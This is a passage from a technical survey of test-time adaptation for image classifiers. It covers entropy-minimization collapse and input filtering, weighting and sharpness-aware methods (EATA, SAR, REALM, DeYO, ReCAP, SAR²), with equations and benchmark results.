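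Niu and colleagues infer from the jump in gradient norm that a few images with large gradients disrupt the model. The timing fits this, but the jump could also be a symptom of a collapse already in progress. Niu and colleagues also tested gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, on the vision transformer with class-ordered shot noise. Loose caps did not prevent collapse, and tight caps left the model only slightly better than the frozen one.

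Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, looked for earlier signs in the features that enter the last layer. They observed that the gradient norm rises continually before the collapse, which suggests that the damage accumulates. They also tracked two other quantities:

- Redundancy measures how strongly different features correlate with one another across a batch. At severity 5 it was steady at first and rose sharply at the collapse.
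- Inequity measures how strongly the model favours some classes when it classifies the average of a batch's features. It equals ln K minus the entropy of that prediction, where K is the number of classes. At severity 5 it grew at an accelerating rate early in adaptation, before the collapse.

Neither measure works on a single input. One image has no correlations across a batch, and its average feature is just its own feature. Inequity then becomes ln K − H, so every step that lowers entropy raises inequity, even when the step improves the model. Detecting bias towards a class requires some memory of earlier inputs.

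### Collapse as a minimum of the loss

A prediction that puts all the probability on one class is called one-hot. A model that gives a one-hot "dog" prediction for every photo has an average entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. A perfect classifier that is certain of every answer has the same loss. Entropy does not distinguish between the two, and using a larger batch does not change this, because the average of any number of zeros is still zero. (A softmax output can only approach one-hot, so in practice the loss approaches zero without reaching it.)

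In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured two shortcuts by which Tent lowers entropy. They adapted the group-norm ResNet-50 to severe snow and tracked each image's logits.

One shortcut to lower entropy is to scale up the logits. Doubling all three logits in the dog example changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so scaling alone makes the model more confident without changing its accuracy.

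The other shortcut is to move the logits of every image in the same direction. Suppose another photo shows a cat, and the model gives probabilities of 0.1 for dog, 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for fox. Adding 4 to the dog logit changes these to 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.48, but the prediction changes from cat to dog. Chen and colleagues measured this shared movement by dividing the length of the average logit vector by the length of the individual vectors. Both this ratio and the size of the logits grew under Tent as the model collapsed.

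In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) argue that growing logits do not usually explain failures in test-time adaptation, because most methods freeze the last layer. Chen and colleagues' measurements show that freezing it is not enough to prevent the growth, since Tent can still enlarge the features that enter it. But scaling does not change the ranking of the classes, so the shared direction explains the loss of accuracy more directly.

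Updating affine parameters can easily shift the model's predictions for all images in the same direction. The offset β is the same for every image, so when an update on one photo of a dog changes β in a direction that raises the dog logit, it tends to raise the dog logit for the next photo too. In a balanced stream, updates on photos of other animals counteract this shift, but whether they keep the model's predictions balanced depends on how confident those predictions are.

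A two-class example shows why. Suppose half the photos show dogs and half show cats, and the model classifies all of them correctly with equal confidence. Each update changes only a bias b, which is added to every photo's dog logit. If a photo's dog logit exceeds its cat logit by s, and its dog probability is p, the entropy step changes b in proportion to s·p(1 − p). Dog photos raise b and cat photos lower it, and at b = 0 the two effects cancel. The table shows what happens after b shifts slightly towards dog, to 0.1.

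| Confidence before the tilt | Push towards dog from a dog photo | Push towards cat from a cat photo | Effect on the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.16 | Grows |
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.15 | Shrinks |

The balanced model is unstable when its confidence is below about 82%, and even a gradient averaged over infinitely many photos would increase the tilt. Above that level, the balanced model is stable against small errors, but the collapsed solution still has lower entropy. At 95% confidence, the average entropy is 0.20 when b = 0. It rises to 0.36 when the bias is large enough to make the model undecided about cat photos, then falls towards zero as the model labels everything "dog". A run of misleading updates could push the bias past this peak, and large single-input steps make that more likely.

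This fits Niu and colleagues' finding that the same network collapsed under severe noise but remained stable under milder noise, because severe corruption usually makes predictions less confident. The calculation can't predict which corruptions will cause collapse in a real network, because it omits wrong predictions and holds the model's underlying confidence fixed. Real entropy updates also raise confidence and may stabilize the model before the tilt grows.

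### A proof of collapse with two Gaussian classes

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, prove a condition for collapse in a simple classifier that learns from its own labels. They define a model as collapsed if the probability that it predicts some class falls to zero while inputs from that class continue to arrive, so a model can collapse without giving the same answer to every input.

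Each input in their model is one number, drawn from one of two Gaussian distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns an input to whichever class makes it more likely. It starts with the correct values. After each batch, it moves its estimate for class 0 towards the average of the inputs it has just labelled 0:

μ̂₀ ← (1 − α)μ̂₀ + α · (average of inputs labelled 0)

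The update rate α plays a role similar to the learning rate. Hoang and colleagues assume that the true class proportions, p₀ and p₁, never change. They also introduce labelling errors deliberately, by relabelling some inputs from class 1 as class 0. Let εₜ be the share of inputs labelled 0 at step t that actually belong to class 1, and let dₜ be the distance from the expected value of μ̂₀ to μ₁. They prove that

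dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ α p₀ [ |μ₀ − μ₁| − dₜ₋₁/(1 − εₜ) ]

The estimate for class 0 moves towards class 1 whenever the bracket is negative, which means whenever

εₜ > 1 − dₜ₋₁/|μ₀ − μ₁|

At the start, dₜ₋₁ equals |μ₀ − μ₁|, so any error moves the estimate. But with means of 0 and 2 and a constant error share of 10%, the estimate would move only to 0.2 and stop there. Collapse requires the error share to keep growing until it reaches p₁, when the model labels every input 0. Such growth is plausible because the class boundary moves with the estimate, so more class 1 inputs fall on the wrong side.

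Hoang and colleagues simulated this with 6,000 inputs in batches of ten, drawn from two equally common classes with means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1, using α = 0.05. At each step they flipped 10% of the labels that had correctly identified class 1. The share of errors rose, and the two clusters merged into one with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, as their theory predicts. Without the flipped labels, the classifier stayed accurate and its estimates approached the true distributions.

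The theorem concerns averages of self-labelled inputs and requires errors that persist in one direction and grow, so it does not prove that Tent must collapse. Its most useful implication for single inputs is that, if the errors keep meeting the condition, a smaller update rate α only delays the collapse. This is because α multiplies the whole bracket, which changes the speed of the movement but not its direction.

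The distance between classes also matters, because similar classes need to move less to merge. Hoang and colleagues found this pattern in an adaptation method called RoTTA after 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C. The collapsed model labelled almost every animal "deer" and labelled vehicles "airplane". Classes with similar features in the source model were more likely to merge, so some of the confusion may be predictable before deployment. Hoang and colleagues' own method, PeTTA, monitors how far each class's features have moved from their positions in the source model.

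### Why entropy minimization helps before it harms

Entropy minimization often improves accuracy at first, which is puzzling given that it has such a poor solution. Press and colleagues studied this by running Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 iterations on each of many corrupted versions of ImageNet. Accuracy rose and then fell. The turning point depended on the data, so no fixed number of updates would be a safe place to stop.

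Press and colleagues examined the model's embeddings, the feature vectors it produces for each image, for 16 broad classes. They grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters without using labels, then measured how compact and well separated the clusters were and how far their centres lay from the average embeddings of ordinary ImageNet images in each class.

The clusters became better separated in both phases in more than 98% of cases. In the first phase, they stayed near the ordinary class averages, and datasets with larger gains in separation tended to have larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70). In the second phase, the clusters moved away from those averages, and accuracy tended to fall more the further they moved (correlation −0.79).

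Entropy minimization seems to help by gathering images into clusters that the frozen last layer can still classify correctly. Continuing it makes the clusters clearer but moves them to where that layer mislabels them. These findings are correlations across datasets, so they do not prove that the movement causes the loss of accuracy. Still, they show that clear clusters and confident predictions are poor evidence that an adapting model is still accurate.

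Press and colleagues also tested whether the early gains depend on images that the model already classifies correctly. They adapted a model to moderate Gaussian noise, at severity 3, for up to 1,000 iterations and measured its accuracy on separate images:

| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 |
| Those the model classified correctly | 10.50 |
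| Those with the true class among the model's top ten | 7.88 |

Removing the images that the model initially classified correctly, 45% of the data, preserved most of the gain. Removing images according to their initial entropy gave similar results. An entropy step can worsen the prediction for one photo and still improve the features that the model uses for others. Learning from a wrong or uncertain prediction is therefore not always harmful, which makes it harder to choose which inputs to discard.

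## Filtering and weighting inputs by reliability

If a few misleading inputs can start a collapse, an obvious remedy is to avoid learning from them. A deployed model has no true labels to identify these inputs, so most methods use the entropy of its prediction to judge whether an input is safe to learn from.

### The entropy threshold

EATA, a 2022 method, updates the model only on inputs whose predictions have entropy H below 0.4 ln K, where K is the number of classes. SAR and its 2025 successor, SAR², use the same threshold. With 1,000 classes the threshold is about 2.76, which is fairly lenient, since a prediction split equally between up to 15 classes passes. With three classes the threshold is 0.44, so a photo with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (H = 0.80) fails and one with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 (H = 0.39) passes.

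Niu and colleagues wanted to exclude inputs with large gradients, which they blamed for collapse. They did not filter on the gradient norm itself because its typical size differs between networks and corruptions. Entropy always lies between 0 and ln K, which makes a threshold easier to choose. To see how well it could stand in for the gradient norm, they plotted the two against each other for images with Gaussian noise and divided the plot into four areas:

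| Area | Entropy | Gradient norm | Effect of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Large | Removes these inputs |
| 2 | High | Small | Removes these inputs |
| 3 | Low | Small | Keeps these inputs, as intended |
| 4 | Low | Large | Keeps these inputs, although they may cause harm |

Area 4 exists because the weight gradient depends on more than the probabilities. Niu and colleagues found it hard to remove the inputs in this area with any filter, so SAR uses sharpness-aware steps to limit the damage they do.

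The factor of 0.4 does not suit every model. On CIFAR-10 it gives an entropy threshold of 0.92. When Seto and colleagues ran SAR on single inputs from that dataset, learning from inputs with entropies between 0.1 and 0.92 made adaptation unstable, so they lowered the threshold to 0.1. They could detect the problem because they had a labelled benchmark, which would not be available on a phone.

### EATA's weights, redundancy filter and Fisher penalty

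EATA multiplies the loss of each accepted input by exp(0.4 ln K − H), where K is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the prediction. This weight is 1 at the acceptance threshold and, with 1,000 classes, rises to nearly 16 for an almost certain prediction. The entropy gradient shrinks near certainty, which offsets part of the increase.

A second filter skips inputs that resemble what the model has recently learned from. EATA keeps a moving average m of the predictions used in earlier updates, and learns from a new prediction p only if

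cos(p, m) < d

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they have no class in common. Seto and colleagues set d to 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. These limits are a little above the cosine between a one-hot prediction and a perfectly balanced m, which is 1/√K, or 0.03 for 1,000 classes and 0.32 for ten. When the model starts predicting "dog" too often, the probability of dog in m rises and EATA skips further dog predictions. This slows a drift towards one class, but it also rejects correct predictions when the user really is photographing a lot of dogs.

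EATA's third component discourages the model from forgetting its original training. It adds a penalty on changes to the weights, which in its standard form is

Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢˢ)²

where θᵢˢ is the source value of weight i and Fᵢ is its Fisher importance, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight. Changing an important weight therefore costs more. EATA estimates the importances from 2,000 images that resemble the training data, and Niu and colleagues note that collecting these is sometimes infeasible.

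Seto and colleagues found only slight forgetting in the one short test they ran. They adapted a group-norm ResNet-50 to severe Gaussian noise and then tested it on clean images. The frozen model was 80.0% accurate, EATA 79.8%, and their own method, which has no Fisher penalty, 79.6%. Adding the penalty to their method preserved accuracy on clean images but lowered it on noisy ones.

### The cost of skipping a single input

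If a filter rejects four in five inputs, a batch of 64 still provides about 13 gradients to average. When the classifier adapts to one input at a time, each rejection means no update.

Seto and colleagues found that EATA updated on only about 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet images under severe Gaussian noise. If each photo had a one in five chance of acceptance, a phone user who took five photos in the rain would have about a one in three chance of getting no updates (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true chance would probably be higher, because EATA rejects images most often at the start, when noise raises the entropy of most predictions above the threshold. More images pass only after the model adapts. On CIFAR-10-C, where entropies are lower, EATA used about half of the first 2,000 images and just under two thirds overall.

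The filter may also reject inputs from some classes more often than others. Seto and colleagues warn that, if inputs arrive in an unlucky order, it could skip every example of a class.

Skipping an update saves time. Seto and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds for a prediction without an update and 45 to 80 milliseconds for one with an update, depending on the method. The saving is largest when inputs arrive one at a time, because standard software cannot easily skip individual images within a batch.

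### REALM: reducing weights instead of discarding inputs

Seto and colleagues developed REALM (Robust Entropy Adaptive Loss Minimization) to learn from uncertain inputs without letting them dominate. They start from self-paced learning, a training scheme that concentrates on easy examples first. It gives each input a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights and the model parameters θ together:

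min over θ and w of Σᵢ [wᵢHᵢ + g(wᵢ)]

The function g rewards large weights. Without it, every weight would be zero at the minimum. If g(w) = −λw, the expression in brackets becomes w(H − λ), which is smallest at w = 1 when H is below λ and at w = 0 when H is above it. This is the entropy threshold without EATA's exponential weight. It is equivalent to minimizing a loss that equals H up to λ and stays constant above it, so inputs above the threshold have no gradient.

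REALM uses a different g, which leads to a smoother loss:

ρ(H) = C · (|α − 2|/α) · [(H/(λ|α − 2|) + 1)^(α/2) − 1]

Here α controls the shape of the curve, λ sets the entropy scale and C adjusts the size of the gradient. Differentiating ρ gives the weight on each input's entropy gradient:

ρ′(H) = (C/2λ) · (H/(λ|α − 2|) + 1)^(α/2 − 1)

The weight falls as H rises but never reaches zero. For ImageNet, REALM starts with α = 0.15 and λ = 2.76. The table compares its weights with EATA's, each relative to the weight at zero entropy:

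| Entropy | EATA | REALM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 6.9 (nearly uniform) | 0 | 0.45 |

At these starting values, REALM reduces the weight of uncertain inputs only slightly. It keeps EATA's redundancy filter and adjusts α and λ by gradient descent along with the model. Its gains do not seem to come from learning α and λ, since its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 37.8% to 38.5% when Seto and colleagues reduced the learning rate for these two values 500-fold.

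In their main experiments, Seto and colleagues adapted group-norm ResNets to severity-5 corruptions one image at a time, changing only the affine parameters, and averaged REALM's results over three runs. On CIFAR-10-C, REALM raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 77.5%, compared with 73.3% for EATA and 69.7% for SAR, and it beat the frozen model on all 15 corruptions. Its advantage was smaller on ImageNet-C, where it reached 37.8%, compared with 36.5% for EATA and 30.6% for the frozen model. There, it lowered accuracy on frost from 47.3% to 43.6% and on defocus blur from 19.8% to 18.4%.

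REALM also improved accuracy on two sets of natural images, from 40.8% to 42.5% on ImageNet-R and from 0.1% to 14.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. No method was best on every architecture. On severe Gaussian noise, REALM was the most accurate on both convolutional networks, but SAR beat it on the vision transformer (41.0% to 36.4%) and EATA beat it on Swin, another transformer (38.5% to 36.0%).

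REALM did not solve the slow start that motivated it. In the earlier test on held-out noisy images, REALM was 0.1 points behind EATA after adapting on 1,024 images and 0.6 points ahead after 20,000.

REALM also depends heavily on the redundancy filter it kept. Removing the filter lowered its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 26.1% to 9.2%, below the frozen model's 18.0%. REALM updates on about twice as many inputs as EATA, but it still has to skip many others to avoid harming accuracy.

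### DeYO: destroying the shape of the object

A model can be confident for a bad reason, such as predicting "dog" because the photo contains grass. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduces DeYO (Destroy Your Object), which tests whether a prediction depends on the shape of the object:

1. The model classifies the image x, and DeYO rejects it if the entropy is too high.
2. DeYO cuts the image into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffles the pieces. This preserves colours and local textures but breaks up shapes.
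3. The model classifies the shuffled image x′. DeYO calculates how far the probability of the originally predicted class ŷ has fallen, a quantity called the pseudo-label probability difference: PLPD = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x′).
4. DeYO learns from x only if the PLPD exceeds a second threshold. Values between 0.2 and 0.3 worked well. It gives more weight to inputs with low entropy and a high PLPD.

If shuffling lowers the dog probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the PLPD is 0.6 and the photo passes. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the prediction probably relied on grass or fur, and DeYO skips the photo. The test relies on shape to identify the class, so it may also reject correct predictions of things people recognise by texture.

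The paper justifies this with a two-class linear classifier. Let v(x) be a list of factors present in an image, such as dog shape and grass, and let the logit be θ · v(x), with a positive value meaning dog (ŷ = 1) and a negative one meaning cat (ŷ = −1). An entropy step moves θ by a positive multiple of ŷv(x). The gap between the average logits of real dogs and real cats therefore changes in proportion to

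ŷv(x) · (average v for dogs − average v for cats)

The input is harmful if this value is negative, because the step then brings the two classes closer together. Suppose dogs were usually on grass in the training photos, but cats are on grass more often in the photos seen after deployment. The dog average minus the cat average might then be 0.5 for dog shape and −0.6 for grass. For a photo that the model calls a dog, with a dog-shape value of 0.1 and a grass value of 0.9, the result is (0.5 × 0.1) + (−0.6 × 0.9) = −0.49. The photo is harmful even if it does show a dog, because the formula does not use the true label. Entropy cannot reveal this, because it depends only on the total θ · v(x) and not on which factor produced it.

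On ImageNet-C images given one at a time, DeYO was 44.4% accurate with the group-norm ResNet-50, compared with 34.5% for SAR and 30.6% for the frozen model. With the vision transformer, it beat SAR by 7.8 points. But on fog, its accuracy with the ResNet averaged 20.7%, below the frozen model's 33.6%, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points between runs.

### ReCAP and SaTeen: confidence around an input

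Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Entropy*, argue that a prediction is unreliable if a small change in the image's features would alter it. Their method, ReCAP, replaces the entropy of one prediction with a loss over a region around it. The region is a Gaussian distribution centred on the input's feature vector z, with a spread based on about 500 source images. For nearby features z̃ drawn from this region, the loss is

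E[H(p(z̃))] + λ · E[KL(p(z) ‖ p(z̃))]

The left-hand term is the average entropy in the region. The other term penalizes disagreement between the input and its neighbours, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

Estimating these averages by sampling would be slow, so ReCAP uses formulas that bound them from above. With two classes, suppose the predicted class leads by s logits at z, and this lead varies across the region with variance v. The average of −ln p for the predicted class is then at most ln(1 + e^(−s + v/2)). A lead of 2 gives the predicted class a probability of 0.88 at z, but the bound rises from 0.13 when v is 0 to 0.69 when v is 4, which is the value of −ln p at a probability of 0.5. ReCAP therefore treats a confident prediction as uncertain when the lead varies widely across the region.

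ReCAP skips inputs whose regional entropy is above a threshold and gives more weight to those with lower values. These calculations need no extra pass through the network. ReCAP took 116 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 110 for Tent and 144 for DeYO. In the same test, ReCAP learned from 19,512 images and EATA from 19,608, so accepting more inputs is unlikely to explain ReCAP's higher accuracy.

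The next table lists single-input results for the group-norm ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Niu and colleagues measured EATA and SAR, and the other figures come from each method's own paper.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Corruptions below the frozen model | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30.6 | – | – |
| SAR | 34.5 | 4 of 15 | 7.9 (fog) |
| EATA | 36.5 | 2 of 15 | 3.0 (frost) |
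| REALM | 37.8 | 2 of 15 | 3.7 (frost) |
| DeYO | 44.4 | 2 of 15 | 12.9 (fog) |
| ReCAP | 46.4 | 1 of 15 | 0.4 (defocus blur) |

Hu and colleagues write that ReCAP beat the source model on every corruption, but in their results it was slightly less accurate than the source model on defocus blur. Combining ReCAP with SAR or DeYO removed this deficit and raised average accuracy to 48.6% and 48.9%, respectively. On the vision transformer, ReCAP reached 65.7%, and ReCAP, EATA, SAR and DeYO each beat the frozen model on all 15 corruptions.

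SaTeen, a 2026 method from Liu and colleagues, builds on this line of work with what its title calls "structural alignment", and it too minimizes prediction entropy. *The Batch Size Can Be One* compares it with the earlier methods, using their official code and published settings for single inputs. The average accuracies below come from ten runs on shuffled streams with a per-corruption reset:

| Method | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 (%) | ImageNet-C, vision transformer (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) |
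|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 25.8 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 62.2 | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 57.8 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| DeYO | 42.9 | 62.9 | 51.9 | 10.5 |
| ReCAP | 46.9 | 65.0 | 48.7 | 2.1 |
| SaTeen | 45.2 | 64.7 | 37.4 | 1.9 |

ReCAP and SaTeen were the most accurate of these methods on ImageNet-C but came close to random guessing on CIFAR-100-C. The CIFAR networks use batch normalization and have fewer classes, and ReCAP's published settings come from experiments on much larger images, so several differences could explain the reversal. A selection rule that works well on one benchmark may fail badly on another without retuning.

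### Confident errors

All these methods treat low entropy, whether of one prediction or across a region, as evidence that an input is safe to adapt on. *The Batch Size Can Be One* argues that this admits confident but wrong predictions, which later updates reinforce.

Such errors are common. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* sorts 50,000 ImageNet images with severe Gaussian noise by DeYO's two criteria and gives the unadapted model's accuracy in each group:

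| Entropy | PLPD | Images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 42,095 | 9.9 |
| High | High | 1,513 | 33.7 |
| Low | Low | 1,426 | 33.5 |
| Low | High | 4,966 | 49.1 |

The model correctly classifies about 46% of the 6,392 images that pass the entropy threshold. Adding DeYO's shape test raises this to 49%, so DeYO still starts by learning from slightly more errors than correct predictions. The entropy threshold also discards about 60% of the images that the model classifies correctly.

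Low entropy can be a sign of error. Waterbirds is a benchmark in which the background can mislead a classifier about the type of bird. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the most errors. EATA lowered accuracy in the worst group from 64.9% to 52.4% and SAR to 53.4%, while DeYO raised it to 73.9%. This was not a single-input test, but an entropy threshold would accept the same confident errors one at a time.

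The errors can reinforce themselves because the filter uses entropy computed by the same model that is being adapted. A step on a confident error makes that prediction more confident, so similar errors pass the filter more easily later. In a complete collapse, every prediction has almost zero entropy and passes the entropy filter. EATA's redundancy filter would reject most of them because they are all for the same class, but this would stop further updates without restoring the model.

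Hu and colleagues tested part of this argument on a class-ordered stream. They compared each input's prediction with those of its 256 neighbours in feature space. Adapting on low-entropy inputs whose predictions were inconsistent with their neighbours' still led to collapse. Adapting only on the consistent inputs worked about as well as adapting on both groups.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* also attributes failures on fog to confident errors. DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen collapsed there in a third to two thirds of 100 runs. This explanation is incomplete, since EATA and SAR also minimize entropy but never collapsed in the same test. EATA's redundancy filter and SAR's sharpness-aware steps may have protected them.

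Those who use entropy filters can reply that the model need only be more accurate on accepted inputs than on rejected ones. On the noisy images above, it was 46% accurate on inputs below the threshold and 11% on those above it. In Niu and colleagues' tests on class-ordered streams, adding the threshold to Tent raised the group-norm ResNet's average accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7%. Press and colleagues found that models can improve by learning from misclassified images, which suggests that some errors are harmless.

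DeYO's ablation on a batch-norm ResNet-50 supports keeping the entropy threshold but suggests that weighting matters more. Tent averaged 43.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Adding only the threshold raised this to 44.3%, using DeYO's weights without either filter raised it to 47.1%, and combining the weights with both filters raised it to 48.6%. The relative benefits of filtering and weighting may differ for single inputs, where a filter determines whether any update happens.

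Newer methods differ in which inputs they learn from. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) keeps both of DeYO's filters. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead alters each image in two ways, one that preserves its meaning and one that changes it. The method treats a prediction as likely to be correct if the probability of the predicted class stays about the same under the first change but falls sharply under the second, and as likely to be wrong if the reverse happens.

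SEGA, a method from *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026), discards the most stable inputs, on the grounds that a model has little to learn from images on which it is already confident and stable. Other filters would usually treat these inputs as the most reliable. After a warm-up period, SEGA keeps inputs whose sensitivity falls between two quantiles of the values seen so far, so its limits adjust to the stream. This removes very stable predictions, both correct and wrong, but a wrong prediction of moderate sensitivity can still pass.

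## Sharpness-aware updates and losses that resist collapse

Entropy filters still let some harmful inputs through, but changing the update can reduce the damage they do. SAR does this by looking for weights at which entropy stays low even when the weights change slightly. Two methods from 2025, SAR² and ZeroSiam, change the loss to make it harder for the model to lower its entropy by giving every input the same label.

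### The sharpness-aware step

Let H(θ) be the entropy of the prediction for the current photo when the trainable weights are θ. Tent lowers H(θ). SAR lowers the highest entropy the photo would have at any weights within a distance ρ of θ:

H_SA(θ) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of H(θ + ε)

Here ε is a change to the weights and ‖ε‖ is its length. Searching the whole neighbourhood would be slow, so Niu and colleagues borrow an approximation from sharpness-aware minimization, an existing technique for ordinary training. For a small change,

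H(θ + ε) ≈ H(θ) + ε · ∇H(θ)

The last term is largest when ε points along the gradient and has the full length ρ. The worst change is therefore

ε̂ = ρ ∇H(θ) / ‖∇H(θ)‖

SAR computes the gradient at these disturbed weights but applies it to the original ones:

θ ← θ − η ∇H(θ + ε̂)

ε̂ also depends on θ, but SAR treats it as a constant to avoid computing second derivatives. Niu and colleagues set ρ to 0.05, the default in ordinary training. On a class-ordered stream of severe shot noise, the vision transformer's accuracy was 47% to 48% for every value of ρ they tried from 0.03 to 0.1, and 40.3% when ρ was 0.01.

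An example with one weight shows why the neighbourhood matters. Suppose entropy has two minima and rises by ½cd² at a distance d from either, where the curvature c is 20 at the sharp minimum and 1 at the flat one. A misleading photo then moves the weight by 0.1.

| | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the minimum | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| Highest entropy within 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.311 |
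| Entropy after the misleading step | 0.400 | 0.315 |

Entropy is slightly lower at the sharp minimum, so ordinary entropy minimization favors it. The sharpness-aware loss is lower at the flat minimum, where the same misleading step does much less harm.

An ordinary gradient, cd, shrinks to zero as the weight approaches either minimum. The gradient at the disturbed weight, c(d + 0.05), never falls below 1.0 near the sharp minimum or 0.05 near the flat one. SAR therefore keeps overshooting the sharp minimum by much more and has more difficulty settling there.

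With many weights, a further expansion shows that the update approximately minimizes H + ρ‖∇H‖. SAR therefore penalizes the gradient norm, which jumped when Tent collapsed. Niu and colleagues found that combining this step with the entropy filter kept the norm within a normal range on the transformer's shot-noise stream.

When SAR adapts to one photo at a time, it protects against the worst small change to the model's weights for that photo only. An update that is safe for a photo of a dog may still harm the model's predictions for cats.

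### The cost of the second pass

SAR runs two forward and two backward passes on each input it accepts, and one forward pass on each input it rejects. On 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise, it accepted 12,710 and made 25,420 backward passes, about half of Tent's 50,000, but took 115 seconds compared with Tent's 110.

SAR can add much more running time when more updates go ahead. Chen and colleagues timed both methods on a vision transformer with the same type of noise, and SAR took 382 seconds while Tent took 193. On a phone, the extra pass need not delay the answer, since SAR predicts before it updates, but the model takes longer to be ready for the next photo.

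### What sharpness adds to filtering

Niu and colleagues tested SAR's components separately, both on shuffled single inputs and on class-ordered streams with batches of 64. The table gives average accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Network and stream | Entropy minimization | With the filter | With the filter and sharpness-aware step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (group norm), single inputs | 24.7 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
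| ResNet-50 (group norm), class-ordered | 24.6 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| ViT-Base, single inputs | 48.8 | 50.5 | 55.7 |
| ViT-Base, class-ordered | 47.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

With single inputs, most of the ResNet's gain comes from the filter, and most of the transformer's comes from the sharpness-aware step. Much of the transformer's gain comes on shot noise, where the frozen model is 6.7% accurate. Filtering alone lowered accuracy to 4.2%, and adding the sharpness-aware step raised it to 37.3%. On the other 14 corruptions, the step added about three points on average.

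The step does not always help. It lowered the transformer's accuracy on frost from 47.8% to 40.9% and the ResNet's accuracy on elastic distortion from 15.2% to 12.2%. It raised the ResNet's accuracy on fog from 18.4% to 26.7%, but this was still below the frozen model's 33.6%.

As another safeguard, SAR keeps the affine parameters in the network's deepest layers fixed, because earlier work found these layers more sensitive to changes. The table does not isolate the effect of this choice. It may explain why the entropy-only ResNet reached 24.7% on single inputs, compared with 21.5% for Tent in the main experiments, although the learning rates may also have differed.

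The complete method includes a rule for restoring the source weights after a suspected collapse. The next table compares its single-input accuracy (%) with EATA's:

| Network and severity | Frozen | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (group norm), severity 5 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| ViT-Base, severity 5 | 29.9 | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| ResNet-50 (group norm), severity 3 | 54.0 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| ViT-Base, severity 3 | 53.8 | 63.6 | 70.3 |

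At severity 5, SAR made the ResNet less accurate than the frozen model on defocus blur, frost, fog and elastic distortion. At severity 3, it did so only on frost. Unlike EATA, SAR needs no images resembling the training data.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of sharpness-aware updates, because SAR's learning rate for single inputs was twice EATA's. The ranking on the transformer also depends on the experiment, since EATA outperformed SAR in *The Batch Size Can Be One*.

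### Why clipping did worse

Gradient clipping needs no second pass, but in the earlier test on class-ordered shot noise, loose caps (0.005 on each gradient component or 1.0 on the total norm) allowed collapse, and tight caps (0.001 or 0.1, respectively) improved accuracy little. On the same type of stream, SAR was 47.6% accurate, compared with 6.7% for the frozen model.

Niu and colleagues chose their caps using this test set. A phone user without labels could not do the same, and the caps may not suit another network or corruption. A cap low enough to block harmful gradients also shrinks useful ones.

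Capping each component can also change the direction of the update. If a gradient has components of 0.010 and 0.001, a cap of 0.001 makes them equal, so the optimizer changes both weights equally instead of mainly changing the first. Capping the norm preserves the direction, but many small steps in the same wrong direction can still add up.

### SAR²: penalizing redundant and biased features

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues extend SAR to SAR² by adding penalties on redundancy and inequity, the feature measures they tracked during collapse. To compute these measures when photos arrive one at a time, SAR² keeps a feature bank with one average feature vector for each class. Each photo updates the average for the class the classifier predicts.

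When a photo arrives, SAR² uses its features c in place of the stored average for its predicted class and takes the other classes from the bank. It computes both penalties from this full set, then updates the stored average c̃:

c̃ ← (1 − λ)c̃ + λc

The redundancy penalty R is the sum of the squared correlations between different features, divided by D − 1, where D is the number of features. The inequity penalty I is ln K minus the entropy of the prediction for the average of all the class vectors. SAR² minimizes

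filtered H_SA + αR_SA + βI_SA

where the subscript SA means that each term uses the sharpness-aware step. Niu and colleagues set α to 1,000/D and β to 50. Updates start only after the bank contains about 100 classes, so a user who takes five photos in the rain would get none unless the bank already had entries from earlier use.

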